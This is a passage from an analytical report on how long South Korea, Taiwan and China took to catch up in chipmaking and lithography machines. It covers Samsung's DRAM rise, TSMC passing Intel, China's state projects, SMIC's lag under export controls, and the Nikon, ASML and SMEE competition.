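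The second risk concerned the capacitors that store the bits, which no longer fitted flat on the chip's surface. Engineers could dig trenches for them in the silicon or stack them above it. Samsung and Hitachi chose stacking, while Toshiba and NEC chose trenches. Shin writes that falling yields forced Toshiba and NEC to switch to stacking, which delayed their 4M chips. This may be true only of NEC, because the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Larger and faster DRAM; radical change in the DRAM business* lists Toshiba as still using trenches in the 1990s.

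Toshiba had a sample 16-megabit chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and it ran much faster than Samsung's. But Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip, in 1991. It took two years to go from a finished design to mass production, while its rivals took three. Shin attributes this speed to the way Samsung combined development with production. Samsung put design and manufacturing on the same site, involved engineers from every stage in development, and used pilot lines to estimate the yield before starting full production.

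Japanese firms also made it easier for Samsung to catch up. They expected DRAM to become a commodity with thin profits, so they invested in custom logic chips instead, while Samsung had nothing else to move into.

### Ten years or twenty-five

South Korea's catch-up time depends on whether one counts from Samsung's entry into semiconductors or from the decision to make DRAM, and on whether one measures when a company caught up or when the country did.

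| Finish line | From Samsung's entry (1974) | From the DRAM decision (1983) |
|---|---|---|
| Working 64K sample (1983) | 9 years | under 1 year |
| First to mass-produce a new generation (16M, 1991) | 17 years | 8 years |
| Samsung first in DRAM (1992) | 18 years | 9 years |
| Samsung first in all memory (1993) | 19 years | 10 years |
| South Korea ahead of Japan in memory (1999) | 25 years | 16 years |

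Samsung's ten years, the figure people are most likely to remember, describes one company's rank in a divided market. The Los Angeles Times put Samsung's share of memory sales in 1993 at 10.8%, though a Samsung director claimed about 20% the following year. Japan's several large producers together outsold South Korea until 1999. South Korea then lost the lead because of a financial crisis at Hynix, the company formed from Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses, and regained it in 2002.

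ETRI (2015) says that South Korea took the top share of the memory market in 1992, but the institute's own history of the DRAM projects dates the country's lead in DRAM from 1998. Samsung took the lead in DRAM in 1992, but South Korea as a whole did so later.

For forecasting, 1983 is a better starting point than 1974, because Samsung made no serious attempt at advanced memory before then. But by 1983 the company already knew how to mass-produce consumer electronics, its staff had nine years' experience in the chip business, and it belonged to a group that could absorb years of losses. A country without such companies would probably need more than 16 years.

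South Korea's success was also largely limited to memory, which made up 85% of its chip production in 1993 but only 28% of world chip demand. The country imported most of the logic chips it used.

### Taiwan: from RCA's process to TSMC

Taiwan's industry also started with an American assembly plant, which General Instrument opened in 1964. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory, in 1973. In 1976 ITRI agreed to buy a complete manufacturing process from RCA, an American electronics company. RCA trained a few dozen Taiwanese engineers in its own plants, and they ran the process at a pilot factory that opened in Taiwan in 1977.

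The process made features 7 micrometres wide when the newest memory chips had 5-micrometre design rules, but it was well understood and good enough for watch chips. ITRI got working instructions and help from the people who had written them, whereas the Soviet engineers who copied the SN-51 had to reconstruct the process from a finished chip. RCA was willing to teach because it was losing interest in making chips itself.

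ITRI then turned its results into companies. The first, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), began operating in 1980. VerWey adds that 19,000 Taiwanese technicians trained in the United States came home between 1980 and 1988. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive whom the government had recruited to lead ITRI, founded TSMC in 1987. The government held almost half the shares, and the Dutch electronics company Philips held 27.5%. Philips also contributed technology and patent licences, and TSMC started in a factory leased from ITRI.

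TSMC was a foundry, a company that makes chips only to other companies' designs. Most chipmakers at the time designed and manufactured their own products, and had to divide their research money between the two. A foundry could put all its profits into manufacturing. It also didn't compete with its customers, so they could trust it with their designs. By combining many small orders, it could reach a volume that none of its customers had alone. Since yield improves with volume, TSMC could learn without first inventing a successful product.

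The foundry model also created its own customers. According to VerWey, the number of chip design firms in Taiwan grew from 8 to 50 between 1985 and 1988, and by 1999 local foundries did 91% of these firms' manufacturing. South Korea had no comparable group of local buyers for its memory chips.

### When TSMC passed Intel

Intel, which made its own processors, led logic manufacturing for most of this period. TSMC had nearly caught up in line width by about 2001, when both companies were bringing 130 nm processes into production. But Intel stayed well ahead in transistor technology. It introduced a new insulating material and metal gates in 2007, and TSMC followed in 2011. Intel was selling chips with fin-shaped transistors, which leak less current, in 2012, and TSMC began making them in volume in 2015. More than 25 years after its founding, TSMC therefore still lagged Intel in transistor technology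 by three to four years.

It disappeared within the next three years. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018. Intel's equivalent, which it called 10 nm, has a similar density but did not reach volume production until 2019. These are the resulting catch-up times:

| Finish line | From the RCA agreement (1976) | From TSMC's founding (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar line width to Intel (about 2001) | 25 years | 14 years |
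| Ahead of Intel in volume production (2018) | 42 years | 31 years |

Intel's difficulties caused part of the change. Intel had usually introduced a new process every two years, but it took five to get from 14 nm in 2014 to 10 nm in 2019. At its old pace it would have had the 10 nm process in 2016, two years before TSMC's. TSMC was gaining ground anyway, but without Intel's delay it would have taken the lead later than 2018. Japan had similarly benefited from American trouble with the 64K chip.

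TSMC's record is a better guide than Samsung's to how long it takes to reach the frontier in logic, though the minimum time is probably shorter. As a commercial company, TSMC could make good profits while several years behind, because many customers did not need the newest process. A state determined to close the gap might spend more and move faster.

### Foreign tools at the moment of success

Shin reports that South Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its raw materials in 1989. The share of equipment made in South Korea barely changed while Samsung was taking the lead, going from 7% in 1990 to 8% in 1993 and 9% in 1994, according to industry association figures given by Mushkudiani. South Korean suppliers did better with materials such as wafers and chemicals, meeting 37% of demand in 1993. Japan, by contrast, was already making about half of its own equipment when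 it took the lead from the United States.

South Korea lacked a machinery industry like Japan's. Samsung chose to depend on imported machines rather than wait for one to develop, and concentrated on getting more good chips out of them. In 1994 just over half of the imported equipment came from Japan, so Japanese toolmakers were supplying the companies that were overtaking Japanese chipmakers.

A researcher at Hyundai's institute told Kim that depending on imported tools was an advantage, because Hyundai could choose the best Japanese or American machine for each step, while Japanese firms tended to stay with their usual domestic suppliers. The researcher had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits with South Korea's high yields in the early 1990s. Any such advantage also depends on every supplier being free to sell.

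Taiwan depended on imports for its most important machines at least as much as South Korea did. TSMC took the lead in 2018 with immersion DUV machines, which only Dutch and Japanese firms made, and bought most of its other advanced tools from American and Japanese companies. In 2019 it began using ASML's EUV machines in volume production. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan has ever made leading-edge chips without foreign tools, so both are censored cases for that milestone, like the Soviet Union.

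## China: repeated attempts since 1956

China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, nine years before Samsung entered the chip business. Since the 1980s it has bought chipmaking machines from many of the same suppliers as South Korea and Taiwan, and since 2014 it has spent far more public money on the industry than either. Its most advanced logic process is still about five years behind TSMC's.

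### State research, 1956–1990

In 1956 the Chinese government made semiconductors a key priority in its twelve-year science plan, and a state laboratory produced the country's first transistor. Five universities began teaching the subject, and in 1960 Factory No. 742 in Wuxi started training many of the industry's future experts. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after Texas Instruments made the first one. VerWey quotes a judgement that China was then far ahead of Taiwan and South Korea and "at least as sophisticated as Japan". This is plausible for laboratory samples but not for production, since Japanese firms were already selling transistors in quantity.

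State laboratories did the research and state factories did the manufacturing, usually in different places, so new technology seldom reached production. The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, interrupted the limited progress there was. Most of the roughly 40 factories of the 1970s made diodes and single transistors rather than integrated circuits. In 1979 materials were so scarce that factories often processed broken wafers.

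After the economic reforms of 1978, the government tried importing equipment. By 1985 state factories had bought 24 second-hand production lines for about $480 million, or $20 million each. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment, entering the industry cost about $50 million at the time, so China was buying old or incomplete lines. Only the Wuxi factory met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20–40%.

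*Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), puts China's lag in 1986 at 7 to 10 years, while VerWey gives 14. VerWey's figure is closer, because Chinese factories were working at 5 micrometres that year, a level leading firms had reached in the early to mid-1970s. By 1995 China had reached 3 micrometres and was 19 years behind. In those nine years it had covered four years of the leaders' progress, an r of about 0.4.

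### Project 908: eight years to an empty factory

The government conceived Project 908 in 1990 to turn Huajing, the company that ran the Wuxi factory, into a major firm that designed and manufactured its own chips. It gave Huajing 2 billion yuan (about $377 million) and arranged a partnership with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. Lucent supplied a manufacturing process and a library of ready-made circuit designs.

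The project took eight years to go from idea to finished factory. Engineering professors from the United States who visited in January 1998 found the plant almost empty. Huajing's engineers did not know what to design, even with Lucent's library, and the company had too few products to keep the machines busy.

Later that year CSMC, a Hong Kong company with Taiwanese managers, rented the factory and ran it as a foundry. It kept Huajing's machines and engineers and filled the plant with orders for simple chips. The process was about ten years behind the leaders, but the factory was finally working as a business. The main problems before must therefore have been the management and the lack of customers.

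Fuller (2019) argues in *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* that state-owned chip firms mostly failed to advance despite strong government support. The firms that did advance, according to Fuller, were "hybrids", which operate in China but have foreign ownership and finance.

### Project 909: on time, with the knowledge in Japan

China's State Council approved Project 909 on 29 March 1996. In *China's major foundry*, Sanford (1997) interviewed the president of Huahong, the state company set up to carry out the project. The budget was 9.6 billion yuan ($1.15 billion), and the plan was to process 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 1999, starting with half-micrometre features. Huahong put $500 million into a joint venture with NEC, which contributed $200 million and the technology.

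NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mostly with Japanese engineers. The factory was running in 1999, three years after approval. GAO's data show China reaching 0.35 micrometres that year, a level American firms had reached by 1994 or 1995. The nominal lag had therefore fallen to four or five years.

Chinese engineers had learned much less, because NEC trained each of them in a narrow task and kept the knowledge of how the steps fitted together in Japan. In 2003 the plant's own engineers told a potential customer that they lacked access to the technology needed to run the 0.35-micrometre process. The venture also made memory chips just as that market collapsed, and lost 700 million yuan in one year.

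VerWey's two articles on Chinese chip policy disagree about whether Project 909 was late. The first says it entered production on time, while the second says both projects reached volume yields only after years of delay. Both could be true if the first refers to initial output. Officials in China's science ministry later estimated that reaching the same level without a foreign partner would have taken 15 years instead of five. They did not explain the estimate, but it is one of the few from China of how much time foreign help saved.

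### Keeping China two generations behind

In March 2001 a senior US Commerce Department official told GAO's auditors that the government used export controls to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial production. A Defense Department official said the same. No regulation mentioned this practice, and the departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that it was policy. But Commerce acknowledged in its written reply to the auditors that it limited certain exports to equipment two generations old.

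If that was the aim, it failed. GAO estimated that the gap was two years or less by 2002. China's eight newest major factories were all either joint ventures with foreign firms or entirely foreign-funded, and their owners had equipped them with modern American, European and Japanese machines.

Between 1997 and 2000, American officials reviewed licence applications to export almost $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and denied about half a percent by value. Most licences restricted how the buyer could use the equipment, but in five years nobody from the US government had visited a Chinese chip plant to check compliance.

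When the United States blocked a sale, China could usually buy elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, let each member decide what to sell, and no other member considered chipmaking equipment for China a concern. In 1998 the Commerce Department stopped an American company, Emcore, from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese research institute, which then bought a similar one from Germany's Aixtron. In 2001 a Chinese chipmaker grew tired of waiting for a licence for an American mask-making machine and ordered a Swedish one. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced American model to the same company.

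The export controls did have some effect. According to VerWey, Huahong turned down bids from IBM and Rockwell for Project 909 because it feared the two companies would not be allowed to export the equipment. American firms lost the contract, but China still got a factory. VerWey also points out that much of what Chinese firms wanted in the 1990s was too old for the controls to cover.

The United States relaxed its controls further in 2007, when it began letting selected Chinese companies import some equipment without individual licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that nearly 97% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on equipment in 2006 went to foreign suppliers. China's most advanced factory was one generation behind American ones, but 82% of the country's capacity was four to seven generations behind.

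### SMIC

SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that switched to the Swedish machine, started as a foreign-owned foundry. A Taiwanese veteran of Texas Instruments founded it in Shanghai in 2000, and it began volume production two years later. It hired experienced ethnic Chinese engineers from Taiwan, the United States and Singapore, and licensed technology from foreign chipmakers. The state helped with cheap loans and a five-year tax holiday. Unlike NEC, SMIC had no reason to keep its Chinese staff from learning the whole process, because all its factories were in China.

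By 2003 SMIC was making chips at 0.13 micrometres, one to two years behind the leaders. China's lag had been 19 years in 1995, so the country covered about 25 years of the leaders' progress in eight, an r of about 3, compared with 1.6 for Samsung in the 1980s. But SMIC made this single jump by bringing in modern equipment and people who knew how to run it, and it did not keep up the pace.

The table compares when SMIC and TSMC started production on each process. The dates could be off by a year, and processes with the same name are not always equally good.

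| SMIC process | SMIC | TSMC equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 micrometres | 2003 | 2001 | 2 years |
| 65 nm | 2008 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 40 nm | 2012 | 2008 | 4 years |
| 28 nm | 2015 | 2011 | 4 years |
| 14 nm | 2019 | 2015 (16 nm) | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2023 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 2025 | 2020 (N6) | 5 years |

Access to tools had brought China close to the frontier, but SMIC's lag doubled between 2008 and 2012, even though it could still buy nearly all the machines it wanted.

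Rho, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, offer one explanation. Chip technology changes often, and each advance builds on the last, so a latecomer has to keep learning just to avoid falling further behind. Standard chips also sell in a single world market, which leaves a weaker producer few protected markets. SMIC must have found it harder to catch up because TSMC, with 16 times its revenue in 2003, had far more to spend on the next process.

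### The 2014 plan and its funds

In June 2014 the Chinese government published guidelines for the chip industry that called for production at 14–16 nm and the purchase of foreign companies. The associated $150 billion investment target covers both national and local money. Before 2014, by one estimate that VerWey cites, central and local governments together had spent about $15 billion on chips in each five-year plan. The national fund, usually called the Big Fund, started with about $21 billion and raised more than $35 billion in a second round in 2019, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry*. A third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

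Estimates of local money are much less certain. The American trade association counted $25 billion in local funds by 2021, but VerWey cites the association's earlier figure of more than $80 billion raised by 2017. Some of the difference may come from counting announced money as raised. VerWey writes that the funds overlapped and inflated the value of their investments.

The state also supported companies directly. *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert) cites an OECD calculation that subsidies equaled 40% of SMIC's revenue from 2014 to 2018, compared with about 3% for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

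The plan met its main technical target. SMIC was earning revenue from 14 nm chips by the end of 2019, although Tiffert dates mass production to 2022. But China fell far short of its sales target. A related programme, Made in China 2025, aimed for domestic production to meet 40% of the country's chip demand by 2020. The actual share was about 16%, and Chinese-owned firms accounted for only 6%. A RAND researcher quoted by ITIF thinks China would need to invest at least another $1 trillion to become fully self-sufficient.

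Much of the money went to projects that never produced chips. The best known is Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), an $18.5 billion project meant to become a leading foundry. Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021) reports that the company told all its employees to leave more than a year after work stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* counts about a dozen prominent failures and puts their cost at $50 billion to $100 billion. Such totals probably include budgeted money that was never spent.

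### Export controls since 2019

The United States started tightening its controls on advanced chips in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. That year it cut off exports to Fujian Jinhua, one of three new state-backed memory makers, and the company's factory then stood idle. In May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei. The Dutch government blocked an EUV machine meant for SMIC the same year.

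In 2020 the United States extended the Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign companies made with American equipment, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. That December the United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced logic and memory. Japan and the Netherlands, the only other important suppliers of such equipment, imposed their own controls in 2023, so China could no longer buy the restricted equipment from another country, as it had in the 1990s. The Dutch controls covered ASML's better immersion DUV machines. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment to its controls.

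The United States then eased its restrictions slightly in late 2025. It delayed some restrictions on subsidiaries of Chinese companies and approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China under strict conditions, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute.

The MATCH Act is still a bill, but its limits on immersion DUV machines and their servicing would affect Chinese factories more than any of these changes would. SMIC depends on these machines for its 7 nm and N+3 processes, and it cannot yet replace them with Chinese ones.

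### Seven nanometres and beyond without EUV

SMIC's 7 nm technology first appeared in 2022, in a simple, single-purpose chip. That puts the lag at four years, compared with five if measured from the 2023 phone chip. SMIC made both chips with imported DUV machines, using multipatterning for the finest layers. It used the same method for the Kirin 9030, which followed on its N+3 process in late 2025.

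Since the controls began, SMIC has taken six years to advance from the level TSMC reached in 2015 to the level TSMC reached in 2020, which gives an r of 0.83. The loss of EUV has therefore added only about a year to SMIC's lag so far, less than the lag grew between 2008 and 2012, when SMIC could buy equipment freely. But the launch of a new process is weak evidence of its cost or yield, and multipatterning raises cost and lowers yield.

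SMIC does not publish its yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes the Kirin 9030 as a production-quality phone chip but expects N+3 to be a poor choice for AI chips because they are much larger. A simple model shows why size matters so much. If defects fall at random on the wafer and a single one ruins a chip, a chip five times as large survives only if five phone-sized areas next to each other are all free of defects. The large chip's yield is then the small chip's yield to the fifth power:

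| Yield of a phone chip | Yield of a chip five times as large |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

A process can therefore be good enough for phones but nearly useless for AI processors. The model is too pessimistic, because designers can sell an AI chip with its faulty parts switched off, or build the processor from several smaller chips. Even so, the phone on sale in 2025 is weak evidence that China can make large numbers of AI chips with the same process.

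SMIC is also much smaller than the leader. In 2021 it had 5% of the world's foundry revenue and TSMC had 53%.

### CXMT and YMTC

China has done better in memory. In 2019 VerWey wrote that no Chinese-owned memory maker had reached commercial production. In 2022, according to Tiffert, YMTC released the world's first chip with more than 200 layers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Adding layers of cells increases a chip's capacity. YMTC's share of world production rose from 1% in 2020 to about 5% in 2021, reportedly helped by $24 billion in subsidies. ITIF's view that YMTC and CXMT have both lost ground since about 2020 is hard to reconcile with these gains, unless it refers mainly to CXMT or to the period after the 2022 controls.

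CXMT had 1.4% of the world DRAM market in 2021. The teardown by STEEL Team and colleagues put its manufacturing process more than three years behind Samsung's. YMTC was level with the leaders in 2022, and SMIC is five years behind.

This order matches how much each product needs EUV. Flash makers depend mostly on etching and deposition to build their stacks, leading DRAM makers use EUV for a few layers, and leading logic makers use it for many. Three companies are too few to prove that EUV is the reason, and memory is also an easier market for a newcomer because the products are standardised. But the pattern suggests that China can catch up quickly on chips that don't require EUV machines, which it can't buy.

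### Were VerWey and Fuller right?

VerWey blamed China's failures on misdirected funding and a shortage of skilled engineers, and predicted in 2019 that the plans then in place would not produce a competitive advanced industry. Fuller predicted the same year that continued support for state-owned firms would bring more factories but low profits and little technical progress.

Events since then support both of them on waste. HSMC failed in the way VerWey described, with local officials backing a project that had more money than expertise. Staffing is also still a problem. In 2020, by Tiffert's figures, only 14% of China's 210,000 graduates in chip-related subjects went into the industry, and SMIC lost 17% of its employees. Chinese firms made up for part of the shortage by hiring abroad, and had recruited more than 3,000 engineers from Taiwan by 2019.

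State ownership has been less of an obstacle than Fuller expected. The Big Fund bought 17% of SMIC in 2015, and state officials came to hold most of the seats on its board. SMIC still launched three new processes in the next ten years, and its lag grew by only one year. YMTC depended even more on state money and reached the frontier in flash memory. Fuller's rule that only hybrids make real progress therefore no longer holds, though the prediction that China would not reach the frontier in logic has been right so far.

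The export controls may explain part of the change, because they gave Chinese chipmakers the demand that earlier plans had failed to create, although they also took away China's best tools. Huajing's factory was empty because it had no products to make, and for the next twenty years Chinese electronics firms had little reason to buy from a Chinese chipmaker because TSMC's chips were better. After 2020 Huawei could not legally buy from TSMC, so SMIC gained a large, technically skilled customer that would accept high costs.

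### Why the answers run from three years to over ten

This table puts two of the conflicting estimates from 2024 beside lags measured in other ways:

| What the estimate compares | Years behind |
|---|---|
| Design and features of Huawei's 2023 phone (ITIF) | 1.5–2 |
| Performance of that phone's successor generation of processors (TechanaLye, 2024) | 3 |
| Launch of SMIC's newest process (2025) | 5 |
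| The industry as a whole (Intel's chief executive, 2024) | 10 |
| Chips that China could make with only its own equipment (2023) | about 19 |

The last figure comes from Tiffert's assessment that China is self-sufficient only down to 90 nm, a process that leading firms were using by 2004. This figure is the most relevant to a complete embargo, and the five-year figure to the current controls.

Estimates of a company's lag can differ even within one article. VerWey lists China as one to two years behind in 2018, with SMIC at 28 nm, but writes elsewhere that SMIC's new factories would be five to six years behind. TSMC had brought 28 nm chips to market in 2011, so by the strict definition the lag was seven years.

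Other large numbers are forecasts of how long catching up will take. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* describes China as "still decades away" from matching the world industry. China could be five years behind now and still need decades to catch up. SMIC's r has been below 1 since 2019, and at that pace it would never catch up.

China's attempt to reach the frontier in logic is a censored case, like the Soviet one. It has lasted at least 70 years counted from the 1956 plan, 26 from the founding of SMIC and 12 from the 2014 guidelines. The 26 years are the fairest to compare with Taiwan, where TSMC needed 31 years from its founding to pass Intel. After more than 25 years, TSMC was still three to four years behind in transistor technology. SMIC was five years behind at the same age, but unlike SMIC, TSMC could buy EUV machines when it needed them.

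## Catching up in lithography machines before EUV

Samsung and TSMC took the lead with machines they had bought, so their catch-up times are weak evidence of how long it takes to learn to build the machines. Companies that tried to overtake the leading makers of lithography machines are a closer comparison, but there are few of them. Japan's Nikon and Canon passed two American firms in the 1980s, and ASML passed Nikon and Canon around 2002. China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has sold almost no machines for making advanced chips.

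### Inside a stepper

A stepper prints a wafer one small area at a time, through a lens that shrinks the mask's pattern. A scanner, the later version, prints each area by sweeping a narrow strip of light across it while the mask and wafer move in sync, so its lens has to be nearly perfect only over the strip.

Four parts are especially hard to build. The lens must not distort the pattern anywhere in its field. The stage, which carries the wafer, must stop in exactly the right place every time. The alignment system must put each layer precisely on top of the last, as many as twenty times for a 1980s chip. The light source must be bright and even. These parts also constrain one another. For example, a shorter wavelength and a wider lens print finer lines but leave less depth of focus, so the stage must hold the wafer's height more precisely.

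The first steppers were slower and more expensive than the projection machines they replaced, which printed a whole wafer at once. According to Hutcheson's article *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* on Chip History, a stepper cost $600,000 and handled 11 small wafers an hour, while a projection machine cost $240,000 and handled 40. But steppers left about one defect per square inch instead of four, and a working 64K memory chip cost about a fifth as much when made with a stepper.

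By 2015 a scanner cost $50 million to $60 million and printed 200 wafers an hour, each with nine times the area. That is roughly 160 times as much silicon per hour, for 80 to 100 times the price before adjusting for inflation. Nikon therefore had a much simpler machine to match in 1980 than SMEE has now.

### Nikon and Canon against GCA and Perkin-Elmer

Perkin-Elmer became the largest maker of lithography machines in the 1970s with a projection machine called the Micralign. Another American firm, GCA, brought out the first commercial stepper. *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries* (Fletcher, Puffert and colleagues, US International Trade Commission, 1991) gives the date as 1976, while the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper* gives it as 1978. In 1982 American firms had 58% of world sales of machines that expose wafers, and Japanese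 firms had 35%. By 1989 the American share was 18% and the Japanese share 71%, with Nikon at 38% and Canon at 24%.

Nikon started on lithography machines in 1976 with a commission from Japan's VLSI project. According to Nikon, it finished a prototype in 1978, sold its first commercial stepper in 1980 and first shipped one to the United States in 1982. The VLSI project also ordered a machine for Toshiba, due by 31 March 1981. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski 1995), an MIT thesis, reports that Nikon had 20% of the Japanese stepper market within a year of entering it and 60% by 1984. GCA still had 48% of the world market in 1984, but the two firms had about equal shares in 1985, and Nikon had 49% by 1988.

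Many people in the American industry thought Nikon had won by copying. Nikon took a GCA machine apart, and one user called Nikon's first stepper "the best built, best adjusted GCA stepper". The head of Nikon's American subsidiary said the company had developed the machine independently, from its own experience with lenses and precision measurement. Copying could explain how Nikon got a working machine quickly, but not why customers came to prefer it to the original. Fletcher and colleagues put more weight on GCA's failings. By 1980 Japanese chipmakers found GCA's steppers unreliable and hard to operate, and GCA did not respond to their complaints.

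Nikon and Canon also had better lenses. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50*, they enlarged the area printed in one exposure from 10 to 15 millimetres square. Each exposure then covered 2.25 times the area, so a wafer needed fewer than half as many, which helped with the stepper's main weakness, its slowness.

Japanese chipmakers helped Nikon improve the machine. The president of an American competitor told the trade commission that Nikon's first prototype was "lousy", but that chipmakers put it in a factory beside a GCA stepper and spent three to four years working out what each did better. A memorandum quoted in the same report says the machine delivered to Toshiba ran without difficulty, but the president may have been describing an earlier machine. In both accounts, chipmakers worked closely with Nikon, and the memorandum specifically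 mentions technical support from Toshiba.

Canon started earlier and took longer. It launched Japan's first lithography system in 1970, according to Canon (2020), but its engineers struggled with the mechanics because camera parts didn't need such precision. The VLSI project asked Canon to improve its projection machine, and the company had too few engineers to develop a stepper as well. The project paid only a fifth to a quarter of Canon's development costs. Pieczulewski argues that the specification was worth more than the money, because Canon learned from it what five large customers wanted. Canon's stepper followed in 1983 or 1984, depending on the source.

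### Why the leaders kept losing their place

For *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark studied every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found that the basic design changed four times, and each time a new firm took the lead. The table gives shares of all sales up to 1986 within each type of machine.

| Type of machine | Leading seller | A leader in the previous type |
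|---|---|---|
| Contact (mask touches wafer) | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity (small gap between them) | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The old leaders usually invested heavily in the new type of machine, and they understood its parts. Henderson and Clark's explanation is that the parts stayed much the same while the relationships between them changed, which they call architectural innovation. A firm that has made one design for years organises its teams, meetings and ways of diagnosing problems around the relationships that matter in that design, and its engineers stop noticing other relationships between the parts.

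Kasper, an American firm, had about half the market for contact machines in 1973. In a contact machine, the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer matters little, because the two touch during exposure. A proximity machine keeps them apart, so the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer, and how well it does this depends on how it fits with the parts around it. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism for its proximity machine. When customers complained about accuracy, it blamed errors elsewhere in their factories, which had usually been the cause with contact machines. Its engineers examined Canon's proximity machine, missed the redesigned mechanism and called the machine a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

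GCA later said the same of Nikon's stepper. Because GCA had organised its engineers by component, few of them were responsible for integrating the lens with the rest of the machine, as Nikon had done. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast the progress of individual components but did not foresee how better lenses and photoresist together would favour the stepper.

This explains why a leader can be vulnerable even to a competitor with less experience. It doesn't explain how long the competitor needs to catch up, and Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other causes contributed to each failure. People interviewed years afterwards may also remember a failed firm's mistakes more clearly than its bad luck. Still, the pattern implies that the best time for a follower to enter is when the design is changing. Nikon, for example, entered only a few years after the first stepper.

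### ASML passes Nikon

Philips tried and failed to build a machine of this kind in the early 1970s, but it kept working on steppers. In 1984 it set up ASML with the Dutch chip-machine maker ASMI, and ASML inherited that work. The new firm started out in a leaky shed, according to ASML's *History*. By 1989 ASML had 8.8% of world sales.

ASML's early customers included American chipmakers competing with Japanese firms, such as the memory maker Micron and AMD, which made processors compatible with Intel's. Pieczulewski writes that the accurate alignment of ASML's machines let AMD pack transistors more closely and so make smaller chips. In *TWINSCAN*, an article on ASML's website, Timings (2021) dates the company's coming of age to its PAS 5500 machines of the early 1990s. But Nikon and Canon together still had 70–80% of the market around 1995, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of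 Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*.

ASML first led the market in 2002, with 54% of world revenue, according to figures from the research firm Gartner Dataquest in ASML (2003). It sold 196 machines, 67 more than the second-placed firm. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML leapfrogs Nikon in lithography league* reports that Nikon then regained first place, and that an analyst expected ASML to pass it again in 2004, with 36.5% of the market to Nikon's 35.1%.

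Part of ASML's gain in 2002 probably came from its rivals' losses in a slump. Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* puts ASML's share of units at 22% in 2001. In 2002 ASML sold only 7% more machines, but that was almost half of the machines shipped by the top three firms. If the two analysts counted in the same way, the other firms' sales must have fallen steeply. ASML had also acquired part of the market in 2001 by taking over Silicon Valley Group, which owned Perkin-Elmer's old lithography business (Brunton, 2023, *7 things you didn’t know about ASML’s history in Wilton, Connecticut*).

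Technology was the other part. ASML bought its lenses from the German optics firm Carl Zeiss. ASML (2002) says it was first to market with machines for 193 nm light, and that it could ship them because Zeiss had enough good lenses ready. ASML was praising its own supplier, but the sales figures support the claim. GCA had also bought its lenses from outside, while Nikon made its own, so a toolmaker can evidently lead without owning a lens factory, as long as it has access to an excellent one.

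Analysts cited in *ASML Holding NV*, an encyclopedia entry, also credit ASML's modular design. A modular machine consists of units that separate teams or suppliers can build and test before final assembly, which makes it easier to improve one unit or replace a faulty one.

Immersion lithography then widened ASML's lead. ASML describes its XT:1250i of 2004 as the machine that brought immersion to the market. By 2011 ASML was selling 57% of all lithography machines, up from 22% ten years earlier, while Nikon had fallen from 42% to 28%. By 2024 ASML had almost 99% of the market for immersion machines. This is an exception to Henderson and Clark's pattern, because the leading firm gained from a change in design, so a follower can't count on every new generation to unseat the leader.

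### SMEE: 24 years without a breakthrough

SMEE was part of a state research programme from the start. The government contracted it in 2002 to build a machine using 193 nm light. The effort fell well short, and the state launched a new one in 2008. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE had a prototype for the 90 nm node in 2011 but has sold practically no such machines. It had more success in the early 2010s with a 248 nm machine, which brought in about $50 million before the company discontinued it for lack of interest.

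ASML sold its first 248 nm machine in 1991, and SMEE followed about 20 years later, in 2011. The gap at 193 nm appears shorter, at 13 years, but that figure compares a machine ASML shipped in 1998 with an SMEE prototype.

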